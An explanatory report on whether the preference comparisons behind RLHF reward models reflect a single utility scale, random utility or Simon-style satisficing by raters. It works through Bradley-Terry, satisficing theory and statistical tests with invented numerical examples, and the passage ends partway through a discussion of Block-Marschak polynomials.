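# Do the human comparisons behind reward models reflect one utility scale or satisficing?

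## What does a reward model assume about how raters choose, and what is the alternative?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons made by people called raters, who see a set of responses to the same prompt, usually two, and mark the one they prefer. The network learns to give higher scores to the kind of response that raters pick. The developers then use those scores to train the language model. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

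A comparison records only which response a rater picked. To turn picks into scores, developers need a theory of how people pick. The usual theory is that each response has some utility to the rater, who picks the one with the higher utility, with some random error. The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes a different kind of chooser, who goes through the options in some order and takes the first that is good enough. Such a rater may pick an acceptable response only because they read it first, even if the other one is better.

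### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the standard training sequence. A language model first learns to predict the next word from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone there is often no single correct answer. But people can usually tell which of two answers they like better, so developers next collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its expected score from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

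Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer, and the dataset stores the prompt, both answers and the preference.

Rating interfaces vary. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows an early Anthropic interface in which the rater talks with the model and then chooses between two possible answers. Raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so cannot record a tie. Other projects use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly discard this extra detail before training and keep only which response won. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes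 that human preference data rarely includes an option to be indifferent, since it seems to carry no useful information about the two responses.

Some projects ask several people about each pair. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an open dataset from NVIDIA, three to five raters judged every pair independently. The compilers averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. For 22% of the samples, the result was zero, meaning no overall preference.

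The reward model itself is often a pretrained language model whose last layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. To train it they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Put another way, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference of their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The training loss for one comparison is

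loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training minimises its average over all the comparisons, which amounts to maximising the likelihood of the raters' choices. If the network scores both responses alike, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 1 it drops to 0.31, and if the chosen response trails by 1 it rises to 1.31. Each step of training pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and pushes harder where the network had the pair the wrong way round.

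Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose A over B. A network flexible enough to fit that pair exactly does best in training when it scores A about 1 higher than B. Training in this way converts the share of raters who pick A into a distance between A and B on a scale, and that conversion depends on a theory of how raters choose.

A reward model assumes that the probability of a rater choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. The scale therefore has no fixed zero and no threshold for an "acceptable" response.

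### Utility plus noise

Suppose four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have utilities to the rater of 80, 70, 40 and 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. This report uses these invented responses as its running example. A rater with no noise would always choose A over B. Real raters are less consistent, and random utility is the standard way to account for this.

In the form that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give, the rater perceives the utility of each response plus a random error ε, and picks whichever sum is larger. The rater chooses A over B when

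80 + ε(A) > 70 + ε(B), that is, when ε(B) − ε(A) < 10.

This definition allows the errors to have any distribution. They may be larger for some responses than for others, and the errors for two similar responses may be correlated.

An equivalent definition uses rankings instead of errors. Each draw of the errors orders all the responses from best to worst, so a distribution over errors is also a distribution over rankings. Conversely, any ranking can be turned into numbers by counting places from the bottom. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) uses this second definition, in which one probability distribution over strict rankings applies to every menu, and the chance of choosing an option from a menu is the chance of drawing a ranking that puts it above everything else in that menu. If the distribution could change from menu to menu, the model would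 fit any pattern of choices.

This general model becomes Bradley-Terry when the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The key step, given in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), is that the difference of two independent Gumbel errors with scale τ follows a logistic distribution with the same scale. The rater picks A over B when this difference is below 10, which has probability σ(10/τ), or 73% if τ is 10. The four responses then have Bradley-Terry scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, which are their utilities divided by τ. Adding the same constant to all four scores would not change the choice probabilities.

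The Gumbel assumption is strong, because even when every rater maximises a stable utility, there may be no single set of Bradley-Terry scores that fits the pool's choices. Suppose that half of a pool of raters rank three other responses X, Y, Z, that 30% rank them Y, Z, X, and that 20% rank them Z, X, Y. This is a random utility model by construction. In pairs, 70% of the pool choose X over Y and 80% choose Y over Z. Bradley-Terry scores that match those two figures put X ahead of Y by 0.85 and Y ahead of Z by 1.39. X is then ahead of Z by 2.23, which predicts that 90% choose X over Z, but only 50% do.

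### Taking the first that is good enough

Simon objected that utility maximisation requires a chooser to attach a definite value to every possible outcome and put all outcomes in one consistent order. He saw no evidence that people do this, or can, in choices of any complexity. He started instead from a cruder scale with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, someone selling a house might count any offer over $15,000 as satisfactory and, if offers arrive one at a time, accept the first one above that amount. Similarly, Simon's chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate.

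Economists now call this satisficing. The version that one can test on choice data comes from Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, and it has these parts:

- A search order, in which the chooser inspects the options. It may vary at random from one occasion to the next.
- A threshold. The chooser stops at the first option whose utility reaches it, and takes that option.
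- A fallback. If the chooser has inspected everything and nothing reached the threshold, the best option wins.

The fallback isn't in Simon's paper, where a chooser who finds nothing satisfactory either lowers the threshold or looks for more options. A rater shown two responses can't look for a third, so they can only lower the threshold. If they lower it gradually, the best response clears it first and is chosen, as with the fallback. If they lower it in one big step, several responses may clear it together, and the choice again depends on the search order. The fallback therefore simplifies Simon's account, though only mildly for menus this small.

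If the rater in the running example has a threshold of 60, A and B are good enough and C and D are not. Given A and B, a utility maximiser reads both and picks A, or sometimes B if the noise favours it. The reading order doesn't affect the maximiser's choice. A satisficer picks whichever response they read first, because it is good enough, even if it is B and they value A more. The satisficer's utilities in this model contain no noise, so any randomness in their choices comes from the search order. Given C and D, the satisficer reads both, finds neither good enough and falls back on C.

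Maximising is the limiting case of satisficing. If the threshold rises to 90, no response qualifies, so the satisficer reads them all and picks the best, as a noiseless maximiser would. Whether a rater counts as a satisficer therefore depends partly on how good the responses are relative to what that rater will accept.

Survey researchers use "satisfice" in a different sense from Simon's. Following the psychologist Jon Krosnick, they say that respondents satisfice when they answer carelessly to save effort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to reward modelling. It discusses raters who have no opinion but mark something because the task requires it, as when a rater gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting. A satisficer in Simon's sense has real preferences and a definite standard, and has judged at least one response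 against it, whereas a careless rater may not have judged either response. The two are hard to tell apart from their choices because both may favour whichever response comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues' proposed check for satisficing relies on this order effect, since it consists of randomising the order of presentation.

Random utility models can represent carelessness by adding noise. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds a parameter for the rater's commitment to the Bradley-Terry formula, with lower commitment making choices noisier. An uncommitted rater in this model picks the better response less reliably, but still more than half the time, regardless of which response comes first. A rater following Simon's procedure has no such tendency to pick the better one once both responses are good enough.

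The other use is for choices with several objectives. Simon considered people who compare jobs on salary, climate and prestige but have no common scale for them. He counted an option as satisfactory only if it reached a separate threshold on each. *Satisficing*, a review of the field by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), reports that he came to think this version more realistic. A rater could well choose this way, rejecting a brilliant answer because it is rude. The model here is simpler, with one threshold on overall utility.

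### Three claims to keep apart

With both accounts on the table, there are three different things one might say about a set of comparisons:

- *One score per response fits.* The choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, at least approximately.
- *Some random utility model fits.* There is a distribution over rankings, the same for every menu, that reproduces the choices.
- *Raters satisfice.* They search in some order and stop at the first response that reaches their threshold.

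If one score per response fits, then a random utility model also fits, because Bradley-Terry is a random utility model. But a random utility model can fit when one score per response doesn't, as the pool with X, Y and Z shows, so evidence against a single scale doesn't rule out random utility. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) provides some evidence against a single scale from Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. It finds that votes between closely related models are more decisive than Bradley-Terry predicts, though its analysis gives one score to each model, not to each response.

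A failure of random utility would not show that raters satisfice, because many other habits could break a random utility model, such as judging a response more kindly when it stands next to a bad one. Random utility and satisficing can also both be true, because Aguiar and colleagues prove that satisficing is a random utility model if the search order follows the same distribution in every menu.

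### Would raters really stop early?

The main reason to suspect that raters satisfice is that responses can be long, and a rater who stops after one acceptable response skips up to half the work. Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure among the causes of raters' snap judgements. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response has an outsized influence on the preference. This is consistent with raters not reading everything closely, but it concerns stopping partway through a response, whereas Simon's procedure involves stopping between responses.

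Some votes also hint that people judge answers against an absolute standard. Arena lets visitors vote that both answers are bad, and 17.0% of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses are of this kind. The paper's model takes such a vote to mean that neither answer reached the voter's threshold. On that reading, the votes are evidence of a threshold but little evidence of whether people stop at the first acceptable answer, because a satisficer who finds the first answer bad reads the second, just as a maximiser would.

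However, Simon's argument was strongest for options that arrive one after another, and raters usually see both responses at once. Simon discussed a similar case, in which a house seller receives several offers at once and takes the highest if more than one is acceptable. A faithful reading of Simon might well predict that the rater likewise picks A.

The task also gives raters reason to read both responses. They are instructed to compare, often in long documents that, as Lambert describes, cover priorities and corner cases. If the scale is for rating *how much* better one response is, a rater who has read only one can't fill it in honestly. HelpSteer2-Preference used such a scale and also collected written justifications. Early stopping seems least likely under these conditions. It seems more likely when companies collect preferences from ordinary ChatGPT users, who ask a question and unexpectedly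 get two answers to choose from. They came for an answer and may not need the second if the first is good enough.

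## What choices would satisficing produce that utility maximisation would not?

A satisficer's choices are random only when at least two responses in the menu are good enough. If only one is good enough, the satisficer always chooses it, and if none is, the satisficer reads them all and always takes the best. A maximiser with Bradley-Terry noise always chooses with some randomness, which is greatest between responses of similar utility, whether they are good or bad.

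Aguiar and colleagues built a theory on the difference between satisficing and utility maximisation, and published the final version in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2016. They found patterns of choice that fit one account and not the other. But the two accounts also overlap a lot, and how much they overlap depends on what determines the order in which people search.

### Six pairs

The theory starts from choice probabilities, which are how often each option is chosen from each menu. An analyst can estimate these from one person's repeated choices or by pooling many people's choices. No two options have the same utility and, as before, only the search order varies. Aguiar and colleagues take no view on why it varies. In their example, a traveller looks for a book before a flight, and the shop sometimes puts thrillers at the front and sometimes romantic comedies. *Modeling Managerial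 Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes a passage in which Simon similarly says that we may or may not know what determines the order.

The probability of choosing an option x from a menu is then:

- if x reaches the threshold, the probability that x comes before every other acceptable option in the search order;
- if nothing in the menu reaches the threshold, 1 for the best option and 0 for the rest;
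- if x falls short and something else in the menu is acceptable, 0.

Aguiar and colleagues illustrate this with three options a, b and c, of which only a and b are acceptable. They give each of the six possible search orders a probability. The probabilities of the orders with a before b add up to 3/8, so the chooser takes a with probability 3/8 and b with probability 5/8. The chooser inspects c first in 3/8 of searches but never takes it.

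In the running example, responses A, B, C and D have utilities of 80, 70, 40 and 30, and the satisficer's threshold is 60. The table compares the satisficer with the Bradley-Terry rater from the previous section, whose scores for them are 8, 7, 4 and 3.

| Pair | Good enough | Satisficer chooses | Bradley-Terry rater chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | both | whichever they read first | A, 73% of the time |
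| A, C | A | A, always | A, 98% |
| A, D | A | A, always | A, 99% |
| B, C | B | B, always | B, 95% |
| B, D | B | B, always | B, 98% |
| C, D | neither | C, always | C, 73% |

The two raters are hard to tell apart on the four mixed pairs, which each contain a good response and a bad one. They differ more clearly on the pairs A, B and C, D. Both pairs have a utility gap of 10, so the Bradley-Terry rater is equally unsure about them. The satisficer picks at random between A and B, which are both good, but always picks the better of C and D, which are both bad.

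### The conditions that characterise satisficing

Aguiar and colleagues prove that satisficing, without further assumptions, fits any choice data. If every option is acceptable, the chooser takes whichever one they inspect first. The analyst can then explain any set of choice frequencies by assuming that the chooser inspects each option first exactly as often as they choose it.

They therefore add an assumption called full support, which is that every option in every menu has some chance of coming first in the search. An acceptable option then wins at least occasionally wherever it appears. An unacceptable option never wins against an acceptable one. So if the data cover every menu, the acceptable options are exactly those that people sometimes choose from every menu containing them. Call these the always-chosen options. Aguiar and colleagues' main theorem is that choices fit satisficing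 with full support if and only if they meet two conditions:

1. Any option that is not always-chosen wins either every time or never in a given menu. Choice can be random only among always-chosen options.
2. The choices do not contradict each other as a ranking. Say that x is revealed at least as good as y if people sometimes choose x when y is available, and strictly better if they also never choose y from that menu. If a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y, then y must never be revealed strictly better than x.

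Satisficers clearly meet these conditions. To show the converse, the proof builds a satisficer from data that meet them. It labels the always-chosen options acceptable and gives the others lower utilities that match their certain wins and losses. It then puts the threshold between the two groups and sets the search frequencies equal to the choice frequencies among the acceptable options.

For three responses compared in pairs, the conditions allow only a few patterns. All three pairs can be certain, if they don't form a cycle. One pair can be random, if both of its members always beat the third response. Or all three pairs can be random. Exactly two pairs can't be random, because they would share a response, which would make all three responses acceptable and the last pair random too. Aguiar and colleagues give another impossible case, in which a always beats b and c, but b and c split evenly.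 The even split implies that b is acceptable, so b should sometimes beat a.

A dataset with only two responses to each prompt can't distinguish satisficing from random utility, because both theories fit a choice between two responses, whether that choice is random or certain.

The no-ties assumption also matters, because a satisficer who has inspected two unacceptable options of equal utility may choose between them at random. Aguiar and colleagues show that if ties are allowed, only the second condition remains. Satisficing can then explain the case where a always beats b and c, because b and c might be equally bad.

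Even choices that meet both conditions wouldn't show that people stop early. Aguiar and colleagues point out that someone who inspects every option, regards all of the best ones as equally good, and picks among them at random would make the same choices. For example, a rater who reads both A and B and thinks "either is fine" makes the same choices as one who stops after the first. Earlier researchers therefore collected data beyond final choices, such as how people's choices changed as they deliberated.

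Satisficing choices also don't show which acceptable option is better. With data from every menu, an analyst can recover the set of acceptable options, the ranking of the unacceptable ones, and how often the chooser finds one acceptable option before another. In the running example, the analyst can learn that C is better than D but not that A is better than B.

### When satisficing is a form of random utility

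So far, the search order could follow a different distribution in every menu. Aguiar and colleagues next consider a chooser who draws an order over all the options from one fixed distribution, then skips any that aren't on the menu. They have in mind cases like a book with a bright pink cover, which tends to catch the eye first whatever is next to it.

Such a satisficer fits a random utility model, because each search order can be turned into a ranking. Take the order D, B, C, A. Put the acceptable responses first, in the order in which the rater reads them, which gives B, A. Then add the others by utility, which gives B, A, C, D. Someone who simply picked the highest response on this ranking would match the satisficer in every menu:

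- From A and B, the satisficer reads B first and takes it.
- From A and C, the satisficer reads C, rejects it and takes A.
- From C and D, the satisficer reads both and takes C.

All 24 search orders in the running example reduce in this way to either the ranking A, B, C, D or the ranking B, A, C, D. If the rater reads A before B 60% of the time, the first ranking has a weight of 0.6 and the second has a weight of 0.4. These weighted rankings form a random utility model, although the rater's utilities never change.

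Aguiar and colleagues prove that, if the data cover every menu, choices fit satisficing with full support and a fixed search distribution if and only if they meet the two conditions above and also fit some random utility model. Their test for random utility is stronger than regularity. In their example, option a's share is 20% when the menu is a and b, 19% when either c or d is added, and 17% when both are. Adding an option always lowers a's share, so regularity holds. But adding c lowers it by one percentage point when d is absent and by two when d is present. No distribution over rankings allows this. When d is absent, the drop equals the share of rankings that place a above b but below c. When d is present, only those rankings that also place a above d count, so the drop can't be larger.

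Many random utility models lie outside the overlap. Suppose that the distribution over rankings of three responses is:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.4 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.3 |
| X, Z, Y | 0.3 |

X then beats Y 70% of the time, Y beats Z 70% of the time, and X always beats Z. A satisficer with full support can't produce this pattern, because two pairs are random and one is certain. The pattern also breaks the theorem's first condition, because Z sometimes beats Y even though it is not always-chosen (it never beats X). It breaks the second condition because Z sometimes beats Y and Y sometimes beats X, yet X is revealed strictly better than Z, so allowing ties doesn't help.

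Satisficing can produce the same choices if we drop full support. Suppose that all three responses are acceptable and that the rater reads them in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z; and X, Z, Y, with the same weights. The choices match because this rater always reads X before Z. Aguiar and colleagues show that, if full support is not required, satisficing with a fixed search distribution fits exactly the same data as random utility.

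A similar result holds under full support, where every option has some chance of being chosen from every menu. Any random utility model can then be reinterpreted as satisficing in which every option is acceptable. For example, members of the previous section's pool ranked X, Y and Z in three different ways. The same choices could come from people who find all three acceptable and *read* them in those orders with those frequencies.

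Satisficing can also produce Bradley-Terry choices, since a Bradley-Terry model gives every response some chance of being chosen. A 73% win rate for A over B would then mean raters read A first 73% of the time. The scores would measure how early raters read a response and contain no information about its quality. So a single scale that fits the data perfectly doesn't rule out satisficing.

Satisficing seems unlikely to mimic utility maximisation this way when raters read from a screen, because reading order probably depends mostly on where a response appears. If it depends only on position, and the interface puts each response on the left half the time, raters will read each response first half the time, however strongly they prefer to start on the left. A rater with a fixed threshold would then choose each response exactly half the time when both are acceptable, and would always choose the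 same response in any other pair. A 73-27 split would need another explanation, such as noise, a varying threshold or disagreement between raters.

### When reading order depends on the menu

Suppose instead that an interface always shows X to the left of Y, Y to the left of Z, and Z to the left of X. All three responses are acceptable, and raters start on the left 90% of the time. They then choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each 90% of the time.

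No random utility model can produce these choice probabilities. In any single ranking, at most two of the statements "X beats Y", "Y beats Z" and "Z beats X" can be true, because all three together would form a cycle. A random utility model is a mixture of rankings, so the probabilities of the three statements can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.7, which violates this limit, known as the triangle inequality.

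A cycle alone wouldn't have ruled out random utility. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that random utility models can violate even the weakest form of stochastic transitivity, which requires that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X usually beats Z. For example, if a third of raters rank the options X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X with a probability of two-thirds each. These probabilities sum to 2, and a cycle of three options contradicts random utility only if the sum is higher than that.

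These percentages meet both conditions for satisficing with menu-dependent search. The first holds trivially because every response is always-chosen, and the second holds because no response is revealed strictly better than another. But as Aguiar and colleagues acknowledge, the same is true of any three percentages strictly between 0 and 100. A sum of 2.7 in real data would therefore be strong evidence against random utility but only weak evidence for satisficing, which would also have fit any other percentages in that range.

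With larger menus, the same freedom can break regularity. Suppose a rater shown two acceptable responses, A and B, side by side reads A first, and so chooses it, 40% of the time. Adding a third acceptable response moves A to the middle of the screen, where the rater reads it first 60% of the time. Adding that response therefore raises A's share from 40% to 60%, which can't happen under random utility. Raters who see only pairs can't show this effect, so for them the triangle inequality is the relevant test.

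### Thresholds that vary

The threshold determines how random a satisficer's choices are. In the running example, one pair is random with a threshold of 60. At 35, C also becomes acceptable and three pairs are random. All six are random at 20, and none are above 70. A lower threshold also leads to worse choices, which *What Can Be Learned From Observed Behavior?* (Boccardi Chalela, 2016) proves for the general case. Given A and C, a rater with a threshold of 60 always chooses A, which is worth 80, while a rater with a threshold of 35 who is equally likely to consider either first gets 60 on average.

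A real rater's threshold probably varies, for instance falling as they get tired. Boccardi Chalela reports that a random threshold is behaviourally equivalent to the basic model with full support. In the running example, if the threshold is sometimes 60 and sometimes 35, then A, B and C each beat one another at least occasionally, and D never wins. A fixed threshold of 35 gives the same pattern of random and certain pairs, and suitable search frequencies make the percentages match too.

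In Kovach and Ülkü's (2020) *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, only the threshold is random. The chooser goes through the options in a fixed order and abstains if none meets the threshold, much like an Arena visitor who votes that both answers are bad. Kovach and Ülkü show that this model is also a special case of random utility. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, let utilities and search order vary together across a population. Each draw of utilities, threshold and search order gives one ranking, by the construction above. A population of satisficers with different tastes and standards therefore still fits random utility, as long as the distribution of these draws is the same in every menu.

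One can derive a more specific prediction from a varying threshold. The rater picks the worse of two responses only if they read it first *and* it reaches the threshold. So if the threshold varies independently of the reading order,

P(better response wins) = 1 − P(rater reads the worse one first) × P(the worse one is acceptable).

The probability that the better response wins depends only on the utility of the worse one. Suppose the rater is equally likely to start with either response and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. B has a utility of 70, so it is acceptable 70% of the time. A beats B unless the rater starts with B and finds it acceptable, so A wins with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. C is acceptable 40% of the time, so A and B each beat it 80% of the time, even though A is better than B. D loses to each of the others 85% of the time.

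This is a random utility model, but no single scale fits it. If A and B have the same log-odds against C, their Bradley-Terry scores must be equal, and A should beat B only half the time. The contrast between good and bad pairs is weaker but remains, since raters are more reliable on C and D (85%) than on A and B (65%), despite the equal gaps. A pool of raters with different fixed thresholds would produce the same numbers. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) models a similar population, whose members agree on the value of every option but differ in their thresholds and search orders.

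Satisficing can produce choices that random utility maximisation cannot if the threshold depends on the menu. *Adaptive stochastic search* (Aguiar and Kimya, 2019) characterises a satisficer whose threshold is fixed within each menu but can differ between menus. This model is more general than random utility and allows violations of regularity. It can reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than a particular rival makes people choose that rival more, and the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more when a new one puts it in the middle of the range.

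Suppose a rater with a threshold of 60 chooses responses A and B equally often. Seeing a third response full of factual errors then makes the rater stricter about accuracy, which raises the threshold to 75. Only A meets the new threshold, so A's share of the rater's choices rises from 50% to 100%.

Adaptive thresholds can also break the triangle inequality in pairs, but the rater has to behave oddly. Suppose the threshold is 75 for A and B, 60 for B and C, and 35 for A and C, and either response is equally likely to come first. Then A always beats B, B always beats C, and C beats A half the time, so the three probabilities sum to 2.5, above the limit of 2. This rater rejects C next to B but accepts it next to A, the better response. If standards rise with the quality of the menu, the rater should be stricter when C appears next to A. Adaptive thresholds therefore seem a less natural explanation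 for triangle violations than menu-dependent reading order.

### What position can reveal

Aguiar and colleagues assume that the analyst can't see the search order. An analyst of comparison data often knows which response was on the left, and can at least guess that most people start there. Knowing the order can matter a great deal. In *Decisions over Sequences* (2022), satisficing is indistinguishable from preference maximisation at any threshold when people choose from unordered sets, but maximisation is only a special case of satisficing when they choose from ordered sequences.

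If a rater satisfices and reads from left to right, swapping the two responses changes the choice only when both are acceptable. In that case, the rater picks whichever is on the left. Otherwise, position doesn't matter, because the rater picks the only acceptable response or, if neither is acceptable, the better one. This prediction is derived from the satisficing model and is not a published result.

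A constant position bias works differently. In a Bradley-Terry model with such a bias,

log-odds of choosing the left response = score(left) − score(right) + b,

and b is the same for every pair. Moving a response from right to left raises its log-odds by 2b whatever the quality of the two responses.

The next table gives the chance of choosing the better response when it appears in each position. The satisficer has a threshold of 60 and starts with the left response 80% of the time. The biased maximiser has the usual scores and b = 1.

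| Pair | Satisficer, better one on left | Satisficer, better one on right | Biased maximiser, better one on left | Biased maximiser, better one on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 80% | 20% | 88% | 50% |
| A, C | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| A, D | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 98% |
| B, C | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| B, D | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| C, D | 100% | 100% | 88% | 50% |

A weak position effect on mixed pairs is poor evidence for satisficing. The biased maximiser also shows little effect on these pairs, because a constant shift in log-odds barely changes a probability that is already close to 100%. Comparing close pairs of good responses with close pairs of bad ones is again the more useful test. A constant bias would affect both kinds of pair equally, while satisficing would produce a position effect only in the good pairs. A careless rater who takes the left response without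 judging it would also favour the left in both kinds of pair.

This signature is weaker when thresholds vary, but it doesn't disappear. If a rater always starts on the left, the better response always wins when it is on the left. When it is on the right, it loses whenever the worse response is acceptable, so the position effect grows with the quality of the worse response. With the threshold spread evenly from 0 to 100, moving the better response from left to right lowers its win rate by 70 percentage points in A, B but only 30 in C, D.

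The prediction for bad pairs also depends on what satisficers do when no option is satisfactory. The satisficers in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* then take the last option they considered instead of going back to the best. If they read from left to right, they would favour the left response in good pairs and the right response in bad ones.

Two problems complicate the use of the signature. First, good responses may resemble each other more than bad ones do, in which case even a constant bias would have a larger effect on their win rates. The analyst therefore needs pairs with similar quality gaps. Satisficers' choices don't reveal the gaps between acceptable responses, so these would have to be measured another way, such as by rating each response separately on an absolute scale. Second, a rater may read both responses, find both acceptable,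 and click the left one by default. This produces exactly the same position effects as a rater who read only the left one, so distinguishing them requires a record of what they read.

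## How can one test whether a single scale, or any random utility model, fits?

The single-scale hypothesis is stricter than random utility, so it is easier to reject. Rejecting random utility also rules out a single scale and every satisficer whose search order follows the same distribution in all menus.

Three responses, X, Y and Z, compared in pairs, are enough to illustrate both kinds of test. The table shows five invented sets of results. The fourth column adds the log-odds of X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, and the fifth adds the corresponding probabilities.

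| X beats Y | Y beats Z | X beats Z | Log-odds around the cycle | Probabilities around the cycle | Single scale | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 0 | 1.51 | fits | fits |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 1.60 | fails | fits |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.22 | 1.80 | fails | fits |
| 90% | 90% | 55% | 4.19 | 2.25 | fails | fails |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 6.59 | 2.70 | fails | fails |

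### The product rule

If X beats Y 60% of the time, the odds of X over Y are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If Y beats Z equally often, then under the Bradley-Terry model the odds of X over Z must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so X must beat Z about 69% of the time. Equivalently, the log-odds around any cycle must add up to zero, because each score enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

In the second row, X beats Z only 60% of the time. No single scale can produce this, but raters with different tastes can. If 60% of raters rank the responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Z, Y, X, every pair splits 60-40.

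Real percentages come from a finite number of votes, so the log-odds rarely add up to exactly zero, even if Bradley-Terry is true. Analysts usually handle this with a likelihood-ratio test. They fit the Bradley-Terry model and a second model that gives every pair its own probability, then double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If Bradley-Terry is true and the votes are independent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each independent cycle. If the data cover every pair, three responses have one such cycle and ten have 36.

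For the second row, the best-fitting scores place X 0.27 above Y and Y 0.27 above Z, which predicts win rates of 57% for X over Y, 57% for Y over Z and 63% for X over Z. With 100 votes on each pair, the test statistic is 1.3, below the 3.84 needed to reject at the 5% level. With 300 votes on each pair, it is 3.9, just above that threshold. An analyst needs about 600 votes on each pair for an 80% chance of detecting this departure.

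A general test like this spreads its power over every possible departure from a single scale. An analyst who suspects a particular departure can do better. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* adds a multiplier k for each kind of pair:

log-odds of A over B = k × (score of A − score of B).

The paper sorts pairs of language models by how closely they are related and fixes k at 1 for unrelated models. Bradley-Terry is the case where every k is 1, so the likelihood-ratio test has one degree of freedom for each kind of related pair. The analyst has to choose the kinds before looking at the votes, since otherwise they could pick out pairs that looked unusual by chance.

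The same paper also uses a check that doesn't require fitting any scores. It compares the log-odds from two models' direct contests with the log-odds implied by their records against shared opponents. The two estimates come from different votes, and under Bradley-Terry a plot of one against the other should have a slope of 1.

All these tests need comparisons that form a cycle. Without one, a single scale fits whatever people choose, as Seshadri and Ugander (2020) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*.

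### Adding a third response to the menu

A single scale also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding a third response doesn't change the odds of X over Y. Choices can satisfy the product rule in pairs and still fail this condition. Suppose X′ is nearly a copy of X, half of raters prefer Y to both copies, and the other half prefer either copy to Y. Raters choose between the copies at random. All three pairs then split evenly, so equal scores fit them perfectly. Equal scores also predict that each response gets a third of the votes when raters see all three. But the raters who prefer Y still choose it, and the rest divide between the copies, so Y gets 50% and the copies get 25% each. Adding X′ has raised the odds of Y over X from 1 to 2. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* traces this kind of example to the economist Gérard Debreu, who in 1960 used two recordings of the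 same piece of music.

The best-known formal test of this condition is by Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden. As Seshadri and Ugander describe it, the analyst estimates the model from menus that include a given option and again from menus that leave it out, then checks whether the estimates differ by more than sampling error. In the example, Y leads X by 0.69 when X′ is present, and the two are equal when it is absent.

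Seshadri and Ugander report that in simulations, the Hausman-McFadden test and its close relatives often rejected the condition when the data came from models that satisfy it, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it when the data came from models that don't. So a Hausman-McFadden result on its own is weak evidence either way.

Even a trustworthy rejection would be evidence only against a single scale, because a random utility model fits the choices of the raters who face the two copies. Evidence against random utility requires a violation of regularity, where adding an option raises the share of one already on the menu. Adding X′ doesn't violate regularity, because it halves X's share and leaves Y's unchanged. To test regularity, the analyst shows some raters the smaller menu and others the larger one, then runs a one-sided test of whether an existing option's share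 is higher in the larger menu.

With three options and data from every menu, regularity is all that random utility requires. With four it isn't, as Aguiar and colleagues' example with options a, b, c and d shows. The complete set of conditions uses quantities called Block-Marschak polynomials, which Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, set out. Each polynomial adds and subtracts an option's shares from different menus. The result is the fraction of rankings in which that option beats everything else in a given menu and loses to everything outside it. In Aguiar and colleagues' example, the polynomial for option a and the menu of a and b takes a's share from that menu, subtracts its shares when c or d joins, and adds back its share when both do:

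20% − 19% − 19% + 17% = −1%.

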